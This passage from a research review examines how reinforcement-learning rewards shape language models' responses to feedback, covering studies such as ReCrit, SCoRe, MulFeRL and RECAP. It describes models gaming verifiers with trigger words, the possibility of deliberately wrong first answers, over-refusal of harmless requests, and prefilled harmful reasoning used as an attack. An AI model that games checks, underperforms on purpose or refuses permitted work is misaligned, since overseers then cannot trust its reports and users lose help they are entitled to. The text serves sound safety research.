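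The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A model that can recognise hard questions could therefore learn to respond differently to feedback on hard and easy ones, even if it can't assess any single comment.

Two of the simplifications affect the break-even false-alarm rate, which is 30% in the example. Some correct answers would stay correct after a revision, because the model would rework the problem and get the same result. If half of them did, the break-even rate would double to 60%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also shifts the rate, from 30% to about 35% if every attempt in a group starts from the same flagged answer and the model revises half the time.

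With these qualifications, a model trained with an accuracy reward learns roughly how reliable its critic was during training. It can learn to make finer distinctions between good and bad advice only where it has its own evidence, such as a calculation it can redo. Wang and colleagues' claim about Think-with-Me could therefore hold only for harmful comments that the model can check.

### Training without false alarms

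Some training methods give a model negative feedback only when its answer is wrong. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the repetition they found in models trained by reinforcement learning to answer in a single turn. When such a model failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. Published models showed a similar tendency. After training, the share of answers that differed from the model's earlier ones fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for one 32B model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5B model.

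Their remedy needs only ordinary questions with known answers:

1. The model answers the question.
2. If the answer is correct, the exchange ends and the model earns a reward, which is smaller the more turns it took.
3. If the answer is wrong, the software replies with a message such as "Try again" and the model answers again, up to a fixed number of turns.
4. The reward function subtracts a penalty for repeated answers.

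The penalty is *λ*(1 − *E*/*T*), where *E* is the number of different answers, *T* is the number of turns and *λ* scales the penalty. A model that gives the same answer five times loses 0.8*λ*. The method improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14% compared with training on single answers.

"Try again" never follows a correct answer, because a correct answer ends the exchange, so *a* = 0. The left side of the inequality is then zero, and revising increases the expected reward whenever it has any chance of success. The repetition penalty further lowers the reward for keeping an answer. A model that learned this perfectly would treat "Try again" as proof that it was wrong. If a user sent the message after every answer, the model in the invented example would lose all its correct answers and repair half of the others, so its accuracy would end at 20%.

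Nobody has shown that the trained models are this easy to mislead. The evaluation couldn't detect it, because it counts a question as solved if any of five answers is correct and ends the exchange at the first correct answer. That is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can recover from errors, but it doesn't test whether feedback would make the model change a correct answer to a wrong one.

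*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fuller critiques but also reserves them for failures. The model makes several attempts at a question, and if at least one succeeds, the method uses no feedback. If all fail, a person or a language model writes a critique of their main mistake, and the software inserts the critique at a fixed place in the model's reasoning for another round of attempts. The weights change only if the verifier then accepts at least one attempt. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 46.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% after ordinary GRPO.

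In MulFeRL, a useless critique usually leads to another round of failures and no update, so much of the bad advice doesn't affect the model. If a few attempts succeed despite a poor suggestion, GRPO rewards them, so the model could learn to discount bad advice about how to fix an error. But the model gets no practice defending a correct answer, unless the verifier has wrongly rejected one.

Song and colleagues examine a more general set-up, in which a critique can follow any answer and the reward adds up the accuracy of every turn. They point out that this reward doesn't require the model to use the critiques and would work the same way if they were meaningless, so the model might learn to ignore them. They say their experiments confirm this concern, citing the finding that training improved the model's second answers but hardly changed its first ones. However, that pattern fits a model that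 relied on the critiques at least as well as one that ignored them.

One of their own methods uses accuracy to filter the results of bad feedback. It trains the model to give its revised answers without seeing a critique. Each revised answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If 60% of the first answers were correct, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.4 and a wrong one gets −0.6. So when a critique turns a correct answer into a wrong one, training makes the model less likely to give that wrong answer. But the update changes only how the model answers without feedback, so it doesn't teach the model when to reject a critique. Their other method trains the model to predict the critiques, and its value presumably depends on how often the critiques are right.

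### When the reward is wrong as well

So far, the reward has always reflected the truth. In practice, a verifier computes it, and verifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative denies the reward to a correct one. If the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

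*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

*J* is the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, a correct answer gets 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so *J* = 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes any reward that correct and wrong answers share, and *J* scales what remains. A perfect verifier has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero, wrong answers get higher rewards on average. Gupta and Joshi note that the scaling is exact only if the algorithm doesn't also divide by the standard deviation.

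Real verifiers vary widely in accuracy. According to the survey, a rule-based checker on MATH500 had no false positives and a 10.4% false negative rate, so its *J* was about 0.90. A language model judging the same kind of answers had a 33.6% false positive rate and a 16.2% false negative rate, so its *J* was about 0.50.

If these errors are random and unrelated to the feedback, they weaken the signal the model gets. They also multiply both sides of the inequality by *J*, which doesn't change whether keeping or revising a flagged answer is the better choice, as long as *J* is positive.

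The result is very different if one verifier provides both the feedback and the reward. Suppose it flags a correct answer and would reject the same answer again. Keeping the answer earns 0, while revising it earns 1 if the verifier accepts the new version. Revising can never earn less than keeping the answer, however often the verifier raises false alarms. The "accuracy" reward therefore can't teach the model to keep a correct answer after a false alarm, and will usually teach it to revise.

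AIPO and Think-with-Me mostly avoid this problem because a separate model gives the advice and the reward comes from a comparison with known answers. "Try again" training and MulFeRL are more exposed because the same verdict sets the reward and decides whether the model receives criticism. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because the checker mishandled language, formatting or notation. If each rejection had triggered a "Try again", more than a third of those messages would have been wrong.

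Many such errors would do little direct damage. A model might learn to write 0.5 instead of 1/2, which is still correct. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026), a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. But a model that learns to satisfy a checker in this way also learns that it is rewarded for giving in to criticism.

### How much noise training tolerates

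Several teams have deliberately added errors to the reward to see how they affect training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. In their main experiment, they reversed every pass or fail result in a randomly chosen share of the groups, then measured performance with the correct test results.

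The clean run scored 89.0% on average in two late evaluations. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within one point of that, and with 30% it was 2.0 points lower. It fell sharply once 40% or more were reversed. But the uncertainty is larger than the differences at 30% and below. At 20%, the results are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points or a gain of up to 1.8, so they don't establish that this much noise is safe.

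The arrangement of the errors mattered too. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the best score was 3.6 points below the clean run's. When they reversed every result in 10% of the groups, it was only 0.9 points below. *J* is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

GRPO's comparison within groups probably explains much of it. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong and an error reverses the whole group, every attempt earns 1 instead of 0, but the rewards are still equal, so the model learns nothing. If errors instead affect each attempt independently at a rate of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong attempt earns a reward. If exactly one does, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and training strongly reinforces it. In groups that contain both right and wrong attempts, a full reversal teaches the model the exact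 opposite of the right lesson, but on average the correctly rewarded groups outweigh the reversed ones as long as they are in the majority.

The next table lists these results alongside those of Lv and colleagues (2025), El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), and Zhu and Kang (2026), as Gupta and Joshi report them. The tests and models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Errors in the reward | Cost |
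|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups reversed, 30% | 2.0 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | Single attempts reversed, 10% | 3.6 points |
| Lv and colleagues | All attempts at a question reversed, 40% | 3.8 points |
| Lv and colleagues, with Llama-3.1-8B | The same, 30% | Training collapsed |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single rewards reversed | 0.2 to 30.7 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Correct answers replaced with the model's own wrong ones, 10% | 1.5 points |
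| Zhu and Kang | The same, 100% | 9.8 points |

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough", while Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two views by distinguishing random reversals from an answer key that contains the model's own most common mistakes. The distinction makes sense, but the results don't fit it neatly. At a rate of 10%, the errors Zhu and Kang call destructive did less harm than Plesner and colleagues' random reversals of single attempts.

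Some of the disagreement comes from the models and the training settings. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning at that level (*J* = 0.4). El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time, penalised the model for moving away from its starting point and left out the usual limit on the size of each update. When they restored that limit in a short test, the noisy run improved by about 6 points.

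Some benchmarks may also overstate how well models tolerate noisy rewards. In one study, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, or training may have brought out abilities it already had. In either case, its score could rise without it learning anything about correctness from the reward. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so it is too early to set a general threshold for tolerable noise.

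The two types of error aren't equally harmful either. In code experiments by Rad and colleagues (2026) with *J* fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

### Errors a model can learn to exploit

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a model can't learn to cause such errors. A systematic error depends on some other property of the response, such as a word or a format. If that property makes the verifier accept wrong answers, and the model produces it often enough for training to reinforce it, the model can learn to earn the reward without solving the problem.

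Egashira and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems, again according to Gupta and Joshi. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study, a language model judge tended to approve responses that began like reasoning, and by the end 94.26% of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

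A low error rate at the start of training gives little protection against this. A model that rarely writes "python" in an arithmetic answer will rarely trigger the error, so the measured *J* can start close to 1, but it falls as the model learns to trigger the error. Feedback could speed this up, because a critique that explains what the verifier accepts may lead the model to a trigger it wouldn't have found alone.

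Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this raises the reward but lowers accuracy. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. If it accepts a share *A* of all answers, and a share *e* of the accepted answers is wrong, the average reward is *A* and the true accuracy is *A*(1 − *e*). If training raises *A* from 50% to 80% and *e* from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by 30 points, but accuracy falls from 45% to 40%. In general, accuracy falls when the loss from a higher *e* outweighs the gain from a higher *A*. The process can reinforce itself, since accepted errors influence each update in proportion to how common they are.

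Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't be used to tell whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Training depends on the verifier's verdicts, so the answers, rewards and weight updates would look the same either way. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, and no correction based on that record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

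Their remedy is to independently check whether a sample of accepted answers is correct, and to adjust the updates accordingly. In their experiments with a language model, this reversed the fall in accuracy. They audit only accepted answers because they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct one. A developer who wanted to stop a model from learning to obey false alarms would have to audit rejected answers too.

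## ReCrit: comparing an accuracy reward with a reward for how the answer changed

In ReCrit, published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues recorded how often feedback turned right answers into wrong ones. Think-with-Me and AIPO did not record this, so we can only guess what their accuracy rewards taught. Xu and colleagues trained one version of a model with a reward for a correct final answer and others with a transition reward, which depends on whether the answer was correct before the feedback as well as after it. They then counted harmful flips and useful corrections separately.

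### How the training works

Xu and colleagues used two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.4 wrote the training questions from passages in scientific papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them for ambiguous or unsupported answers. For each question, the training goes through these steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at an answer.
2. The software replies to each attempt with a message that it picks at random. An opposing message challenges the answer, a neutral one asks the model to verify it, and a supportive one affirms it.
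3. The model answers again.
4. A judge marks both answers as right or wrong, and the two marks determine the reward. (In the code that Xu and colleagues released, the judge is a language model.)
5. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and updates the model.

To save time, the software stops waiting once three-quarters of the attempts in a batch have a second answer, and it treats the rest as having kept their first answer. When it waited for every attempt, the 9B model's average accuracy after feedback was slightly higher (56.42% instead of 55.59%), but each training step took 204 seconds instead of 191.

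The messages contain no scientific information, and their tone doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Xu and colleagues mixed the three attitudes so that the model couldn't learn a shortcut, such as changing its answer whenever somebody objects. The model's best strategy is to ignore the tone and recheck its work.

The user's message in ReCrit offers no advice to follow, so a useful correction comes from the model rechecking the problem. In one example, the model had to count the carbon signals in the NMR spectrum of a cube-shaped molecule. It assumed too much symmetry and answered 3. When the user asked it to verify its reasoning, it reworked the symmetry and correctly answered 5. A model that thoroughly learned to rely on its own reasoning over the user's message might also ignore the results of a reliable test suite, but ReCrit includes no feedback of that kind.

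### Two rewards for the same four attempts

The transition reward has four values:

- +1.0 if a wrong answer becomes right
- +0.6 if a right answer stays right
- −0.1 if a wrong answer stays wrong
- −1.0 if a right answer becomes wrong

The full reward also has terms for format, length and repetition, which the following example leaves out. Suppose that a group consists of four attempts at the same question, one with each outcome. The accuracy rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The transition rewards average 0.125 with a standard deviation of about 0.76. GRPO then calculates these advantages:

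| Outcome | Accuracy reward | Advantage | Transition reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | +1.00 | +1.0 | +1.15 |
| Right both times | 1 | +1.00 | +0.6 | +0.63 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | −1.00 | −0.1 | −0.30 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1.00 | −1.0 | −1.48 |

A harmful flip gets the same accuracy reward as an answer that was wrong all along, but by far the lowest transition reward of any outcome.

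The two rewards are more similar than they look in the table, because once the feedback arrives, the model can only change its second answer. Under the transition reward, keeping a right first answer earns 1.6 more than replacing it with a wrong one, and correcting a wrong first answer earns 1.1 more than leaving it wrong. Under the accuracy reward, both differences are 1. So if training affected only the second answer, the transition reward would work roughly like an accuracy reward that gives about 45% more weight to questions the model first got right. In the earlier example of a model that keeps or revises flagged answers, this extra weight would lower the break-even false-alarm rate from 30% to about 21%.

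The advantages differ only when a group contains both right and wrong first answers. If all the first answers are right, each attempt's reward is either +0.6 or −1.0, and GRPO's rescaling turns these into the same advantages that rewards of 1 and 0 would give. The same is true if all the first answers are wrong.

If two attempts in a group repair wrong answers and two keep right ones, all four earn an accuracy reward of 1, so the model learns nothing from them under that reward. Under the transition reward, the repairs get an advantage of +1 and the kept answers get −1, so this update makes keeping a right answer less likely. If one of the kept answers had instead become wrong, its advantage would have been −1.70, so training should still favour keeping right answers on average. But that comparison would be rare for a model that seldom changes right answers to wrong ones.

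Xu and colleagues found that rewards varied more within groups under the transition reward than under the accuracy reward, both early and late in training. They see this as one reason the transition reward succeeded, but the example shows that some of the extra variation may be of little use.

A repaired answer also earns more than one that was right from the start, so the reward could in principle teach a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. Xu and colleagues reduce this incentive by basing most of the update on the second answer. There is no clear sign that either model learned to do this. Average first-answer accuracy rose from 45.3% to 46.6% for the 9B model and fell from 39.2% to 37.9% for the 4B model.

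### What each reward changed

Xu and colleagues tested the models on chemistry questions from ChemBench, biomedical questions from TRQA and earth science questions from EarthSE. In their ablation, they started from the untrained 9B model and added one component at a time. The table gives averages over the three sets, with corrections and flips as shares of all questions.

| Version | Useful corrections | Harmful flips | Net gain | Accuracy after feedback |
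|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.78% | 2.68% | +0.11 | 45.40% |
| Accuracy reward | 3.89% | 3.72% | +0.17 | 45.03% |
| Transition reward instead | 7.54% | 3.33% | +4.21 | 50.12% |
| + Calibrated weights | 7.27% | 2.17% | +5.10 | 51.24% |
| + More weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | +6.43 | 53.00% |
| + Finalization module | 13.54% | 4.58% | +8.97 | 55.59% |

The accuracy reward increased corrections and flips by about one percentage point each, so the net gain hardly changed. The model abandoned about 6% of its correct answers before this training and about 8% after it. This is the most direct evidence so far against the claim that an accuracy reward teaches a model to discount bad feedback.

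The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The accuracy reward didn't improve the model's first answers either (their accuracy went from 45.3% to 44.9%), so this run seems to have taught the model very little. It shows that adding an accuracy reward isn't enough to teach a model to discount wrong feedback, but it's less informative about training that does make the model more accurate. The increase in flips was also only six or seven questions.

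The biggest improvement, a five-point rise in accuracy after feedback, came with the first transition reward. Xu and colleagues give the weights only for the calibrated version that followed. If the first version had used equal weights, with +1 for both correct endings and −1 for both wrong ones, it would have been the accuracy reward on a different scale, and GRPO would have computed the same advantages from it. The rise therefore came either from unequal weights that the paper doesn't report or from something else that changed between the two runs.

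The results of the next two steps are closer to what one would expect from the weights. Calibration cut harmful flips from 3.33% to 2.17% and left corrections almost unchanged, which fits a reward that puts more weight on protecting right answers. Concentrating the update on the second answer then cut harmful flips to 1.68%. After this step, the model abandoned under 4% of its correct answers, down from about 6% before training, and repaired about 15% of its wrong ones, up from 5%. *h* and *c* usually rise or fall together, but here *h* fell while *c* rose.

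Corrections rose from 18 questions to about 50, and flips fell from 17 to about 10. The rise in corrections is too large to be chance, but the fall in flips could be.

### The finalization module

The last row of the table involves the finalization module, a second language model of the same size that Xu and colleagues trained separately on worked examples. It reads the question and the candidate answers from the conversation, reasons briefly and gives the option that counts as the final answer.

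Xu and colleagues describe its job as putting the answer into a consistent form, but it must also be changing some answers outright. It raised corrections from 8.11% to 13.54% of all questions and harmful flips from 1.68% to 4.58%. Reformatting alone could add corrections by making right answers readable to the scoring software, but it should rarely make right answers wrong.

With the module, the 9B system abandons nearly 10% of its correct answers under feedback, more than the untrained model does. It still does better overall because it corrects many more wrong answers. The version without the module is more relevant for readers interested mainly in resistance to wrong feedback.

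The module also complicates the comparison with other training methods. The untrained model's scores are the same in the ablation and in the main results, so it evidently didn't use the module, and the other methods presumably didn't either. Even without the module, the 9B model trained with ReCrit averaged 53.00% after feedback, against 48.93% for the best of the other methods.

### The penalty for staying wrong

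The results were sensitive to the penalty for a persistent error. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 increased useful corrections from 3.48% to 5.09%, but at 0.4, corrections fell sharply and harmful flips increased.

A larger penalty for leaving an answer wrong gives the model more reason to change any answer that may be wrong. If it can't tell which answers are wrong, it will change some right ones too, which would explain the extra flips. It doesn't explain why corrections fell, because the difference in reward between correcting an answer and leaving it wrong had grown from 1.1 to 1.4, which should have encouraged corrections. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model overreacted to criticism and changed answers without good evidence. The correction rate of 5.09% is also lower than the rates in the ablation with the same penalty, so this test probably used a different set-up, and 0.1 may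 not be the best penalty in every set-up.

### Comparison with other training methods

The ChemBench test had 200 questions. Xu and colleagues don't give the size of the other two sets, but the scores move in steps that fit 172 questions for TRQA and 250 for EarthSE. On that assumption, there were 622 questions in all, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | 4B: correct answers lost | 4B: wrong answers repaired | 9B: correct answers lost | 9B: wrong answers repaired |
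|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9 of 248 | 2 of 374 | 17 of 285 | 18 of 337 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13 of 254 | 7 of 368 | 13 of 294 | 17 of 328 |
| GRPO with an accuracy reward | 11 of 259 | 7 of 363 | 9 of 298 | 10 of 324 |
| Critique-GRPO | 13 of 248 | 30 of 374 | 18 of 295 | 32 of 327 |
| ReCrit, full system | 33 of 240 | 121 of 382 | 28 of 294 | 84 of 328 |

The drawback of ReCrit's approach is clearest in the 4B model. The trained model lost 13.8% of its correct answers, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model, but it also corrected 31.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 0.5%. The increase in lost answers is too large to be chance for the 4B model, but not for the 9B model.

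The GRPO row is a second test of an accuracy reward. Its average accuracy after feedback was 47.4%, compared with 45.03% for the accuracy reward in the ablation, probably because the two runs started from different models. Xu and colleagues started the GRPO baseline from the version with supervised fine-tuning, which already scored 47.1%, but they describe the ablation as building on the untrained model, which scored 45.4%. Neither run moved more than half a point from its apparent starting score.

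The two runs also changed the model's behaviour in opposite directions. In the ablation, the accuracy reward made both harmful flips and corrections more common. In the GRPO baseline, harmful flips fell from 13 to 9 and corrections from 17 to 10, which may mean the model became a little less responsive to feedback of any kind. Both changes could be noise because so few questions were involved.

The baseline is relevant to the claim only if the model received feedback during training. Xu and colleagues don't say outright that it did, but their timing comparison implies it. They compare ReCrit with a slower procedure in which every attempt waits for the slowest first answer before the feedback turn begins. They label this procedure GRPO, and its accuracy is the same as the baseline's.

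Xu and colleagues tried several versions of supervised fine-tuning. The stronger versions produced more corrections but also more flips, and in the strongest, flips outnumbered corrections.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the best of the alternatives. It adds written critiques to ordinary GRPO. As in MulFeRL, the model receives critiques only if all its attempts at a question fail. The model then trains on the original attempts and a selection of the revised ones, with an ordinary accuracy reward.

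Critique-GRPO targets questions on which ordinary training had stalled. One model still failed about 29% of its training questions after reinforcement learning. When told only that its solutions were incorrect, it fixed at least one attempt on 7% of these questions. With a step-by-step critique, it did so on 55%. On eight reasoning benchmarks, Critique-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score to 68.3%, compared with 63.8% for GRPO.

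Critique-GRPO gives a model practice in repairing wrong answers but hardly any in defending right ones, and its results in ReCrit's test fit this. Starting from the supervised fine-tuned models, it raised the number of repaired answers from 7 to 30 for the 4B model and from 17 to 32 for the 9B model. Harmful flips stayed at 13 for the 4B model and rose from 13 to 18 for the 9B model. Training without false alarms did not make the models much easier to mislead in this test, but ReCrit's feedback was mostly mild and may not have tested this very hard.

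### How hard the feedback pushed

Before training, the models made few harmful flips, so no reward could have removed many. The 4B model abandoned only 9 of its 248 correct answers and the 9B model 17 of 285, far fewer than most of the models that received flat denials in other tests. Preventing every harmful flip would have raised the 9B model's accuracy by less than three points. Most of the possible improvement was in correcting wrong answers, so it isn't surprising that the most successful method mainly increased corrections.

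Xu and colleagues also don't report results separately for the three kinds of message. If each kind was equally common in the test and every flip followed an opposing message, the untrained 9B model abandoned about 18% of its correct answers under opposition. If every flip instead followed a neutral request, it never gave in to opposition. The three full conversations in the paper's appendix all use the same neutral request, and the project page describes a robust model as one that stays stable under "verification or weak opposing feedback". The experiment may therefore measure how models review their work more than how they respond to somebody who insists they are wrong.

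The questions are closed-form and mostly multiple-choice, which makes it easy to judge whether an answer changed for the better but also allows lucky corrections. With four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. Random switching can't explain ReCrit's results, though, because the 9B model corrected a quarter of its wrong answers while abandoning fewer than one in ten of its right ones. To correct that many by chance, it would have had to change about three-quarters of its wrong answers, and it would have abandoned right answers at the same rate.

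Xu and colleagues allow only one round of feedback per question and leave open-ended tasks and longer exchanges to later work. A transition reward also requires judging two answers reliably instead of one. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct first answer and then accepts the same answer the second time, the model receives the full +1.0 for a correction it didn't make.

### Models that flipped more often before training

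An older experiment suggests that accuracy training does more when there are more harmful flips to remove. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which used a form of transition reward well before ReCrit. The model answers a question, receives a request to look for mistakes that doesn't reveal whether there are any, and answers again. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

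*r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *α* sets the size of the bonus and should ideally be above 1. With *α* = 1, a correction earns 2, a right answer that stays right earns 1, a persistent error earns 0 and a harmful flip earns −1. The order is the same as in ReCrit.

On 500 mathematics problems, the base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones when it reviewed them, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training with SCoRe, it changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second.

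Much of that improvement didn't depend on the bonus. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points from the first answer to the second with the bonus and by 2.6 points without it, a difference of nine problems. The version without the bonus kept SCoRe's preliminary stage, which trains the second answer while holding the first close to the base model's.

The researchers also trained a version only to give single answers. Its accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.4% when it reviewed its answers. If it had flipped right answers and corrected wrong ones at the base model's rates, it would have lost about 15 points instead of 2.4. Corrections alone could explain the difference only if the model had fixed 42% of its wrong answers, compared with about 10% before training. It almost certainly made far fewer harmful flips, although its training included no second turn and no reward for how an answer changed.

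The improvement may have had a drawback. When the researchers rewarded only the accuracy of the second answer and skipped the preliminary stage, the model soon learned to leave most of its answers unchanged. They point out that a model can do equally well on the training questions by learning to repair its first answer or by learning to give its best answer the first time and never change it. An accuracy reward doesn't favor the first strategy, and the second is apparently easier to learn.

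Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) provide more recent support for accuracy rewards in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They trained SmolLM3-3B on true/false questions that came with a user's opinion, then asked it 100 new questions with and without such an opinion. Before training, the opinion changed 23% of its answers. Their own method reduced this to 4%, and GRPO with a reward for correct answers reduced it about as much.

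Their own reward doesn't use the correct answer. The model answers each question 64 times, each time also guessing how many people would answer "true". An answer earns more if it is more common among the 64 attempts than the guesses implied. With this reward, the model's accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. So this model could learn to resist the user without an accuracy reward, although an accuracy reward was also enough.

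Mytsyk and colleagues ran each version once, and the user in their experiment states an opinion before the model answers, so it isn't feedback on the model's work. Their groups of attempts were also much larger than the groups of four in Xu and colleagues' GRPO baseline. A model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, and this is less likely in a larger group. That might help explain why accuracy training had a clear effect in their experiment and almost none in ReCrit. But their 4% counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so a model could score that low by ignoring users whether they are right or wrong.

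## RECAP: training on deliberately flawed reasoning

Unlike ReCrit, which changed the reward, RECAP keeps a reward that depends only on the final response and changes how the model's reasoning begins. In some training attempts, the reasoning trace opens with a flawed passage written by another model, and the model being trained has to continue from there. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the method Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They released the paper in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

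RECAP is mainly about safety, or whether a model refuses harmful requests and still helps with harmless ones. The flawed passage is also unlabelled, so it's only a borderline case of feedback. But unlike Think-with-Me and AIPO, RECAP has a control with the same training and reward and no flawed passages.

### How the flawed starts enter training

The main experiment used 5,000 prompts of three kinds.

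| Prompts | Flawed start | Reward for the final response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | Reasoning that goes along with the request | A safety score from Granite Guardian, a model that detects harmful text |
| 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse | Reasoning that argues for refusing | 0, 0.5 or 1 from a judge model, depending on whether the reply helps |
| 3,000 mathematics problems | None | Whether the answer is correct |

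For the harmful requests, the flawed starts came from R1-Qwen-7B, which has had little safety training. It wrote five traces per request, and the researchers kept one that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, or the least safe of the five if none was marked unsafe. For the harmless requests, they fine-tuned the same model on safety examples until it refused too often, then collected its traces. They cut each trace to 500 words and attached one to half of the harmful and harmless requests, or about 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts.

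The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, compares their rewards. If the prompt has a flawed start, all 16 attempts continue from it, and only the text the model writes after it is used to update the weights. AIPO also trains on outside text. Doing that here would make the flawed passage more likely whenever the model recovered from it.

When the model follows the flawed start, it gives a harmful reply or a needless refusal and gets little reward. To score well, it has to override the start, although no part of the reward is specifically for doing so.

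### The reward with and without flawed starts

Peng and colleagues trained R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-14B, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They then gave both models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, once normally and once with the first 200 words of an unsafe trace by R1-Qwen-1.5B. None of the starts used in training came from that model. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4o judged safe.

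| Model and training | Ordinary start | Flawed start | Safe replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, untrained | 57.8% | 45.1% | 22% |
| R1-Llama-8B, reward alone | 96.8% | 79.2% | 18% |
| R1-Llama-8B, RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, untrained | 68.7% | 49.2% | 28% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, reward alone | 99.0% | 80.5% | 19% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1% |

The last column shows the drop divided by the score with an ordinary start. This ratio is a lower bound on the safety equivalent of *h*, because some replies may have changed from unsafe to safe.

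Training with the reward alone mostly made R1-Llama-8B safer in general. Its safety score rose by 34 points after a flawed start and by 39 points after an ordinary one, and a flawed start still reduced its safe replies by nearly a fifth. Adding flawed starts to the training almost eliminated that loss. This is the clearest evidence so far that a reward for the final response teaches much more resistance to flawed reasoning when the training includes examples of it.

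The result held in several variations. With a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, R1-Llama-8B scored 84.7% after a flawed start when trained without RECAP and 96.5% when trained with it. Qwen3-4B improved from 80.2% to 99.7%, whether the flawed starts in training came from R1-Qwen-7B or from a small Llama model. Three human annotators checked 250 replies and rated 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, compared with 82.0% for the reward alone.

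The benefit carried over to inputs without a flawed start. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 72.9% to 88.8% for the 8B model and from 77.6% to 91.7% for the 14B model. RECAP trailed ordinary training on this test at first but later overtook it. The RECAP-trained model also questioned its own reasoning in 74.2% of these traces, compared with 43.9% for the model trained with the reward alone. After a flawed start, 69% of the first instances of self-questioning came after the first quarter of the model's own text, so the model wasn't just reacting to the end of the borrowed passage.

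In a harder test, an attacker supplied the entire trace, and the model had to reply without reasoning of its own. RECAP's models still gave safe replies to 98.1% and 96.5% of the requests, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% for the reward alone. The models had no chance to correct themselves while reasoning, so their replies must have become less dependent on the trace. This helps when the trace is bad but could be a drawback when it is good.

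### Refusals, mathematics and length

Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, which measures this, training with the reward alone lowered the 8B model's rate of helpful replies from 90.4% to 78.0%, while training with RECAP resulted in 91.9%. The 14B model scored 96.8% with either method. The 8B model gained less from RECAP under the safe-or-unsafe version of the reward, scoring 89.2% without RECAP and 95.2% with it.

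RECAP didn't harm the models' math performance. Averaged over three runs, the 8B model scored 84.3% on MATH500 with RECAP, compared with 83.1% with the reward alone and 81.1% before training. On AIME 2024, where a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, it scored 72.2% with RECAP, 64.5% with the reward alone and 71.1% before training. RECAP's lead over the reward alone on AIME is only about two problems, and the 14B model showed no difference between the two on that test.

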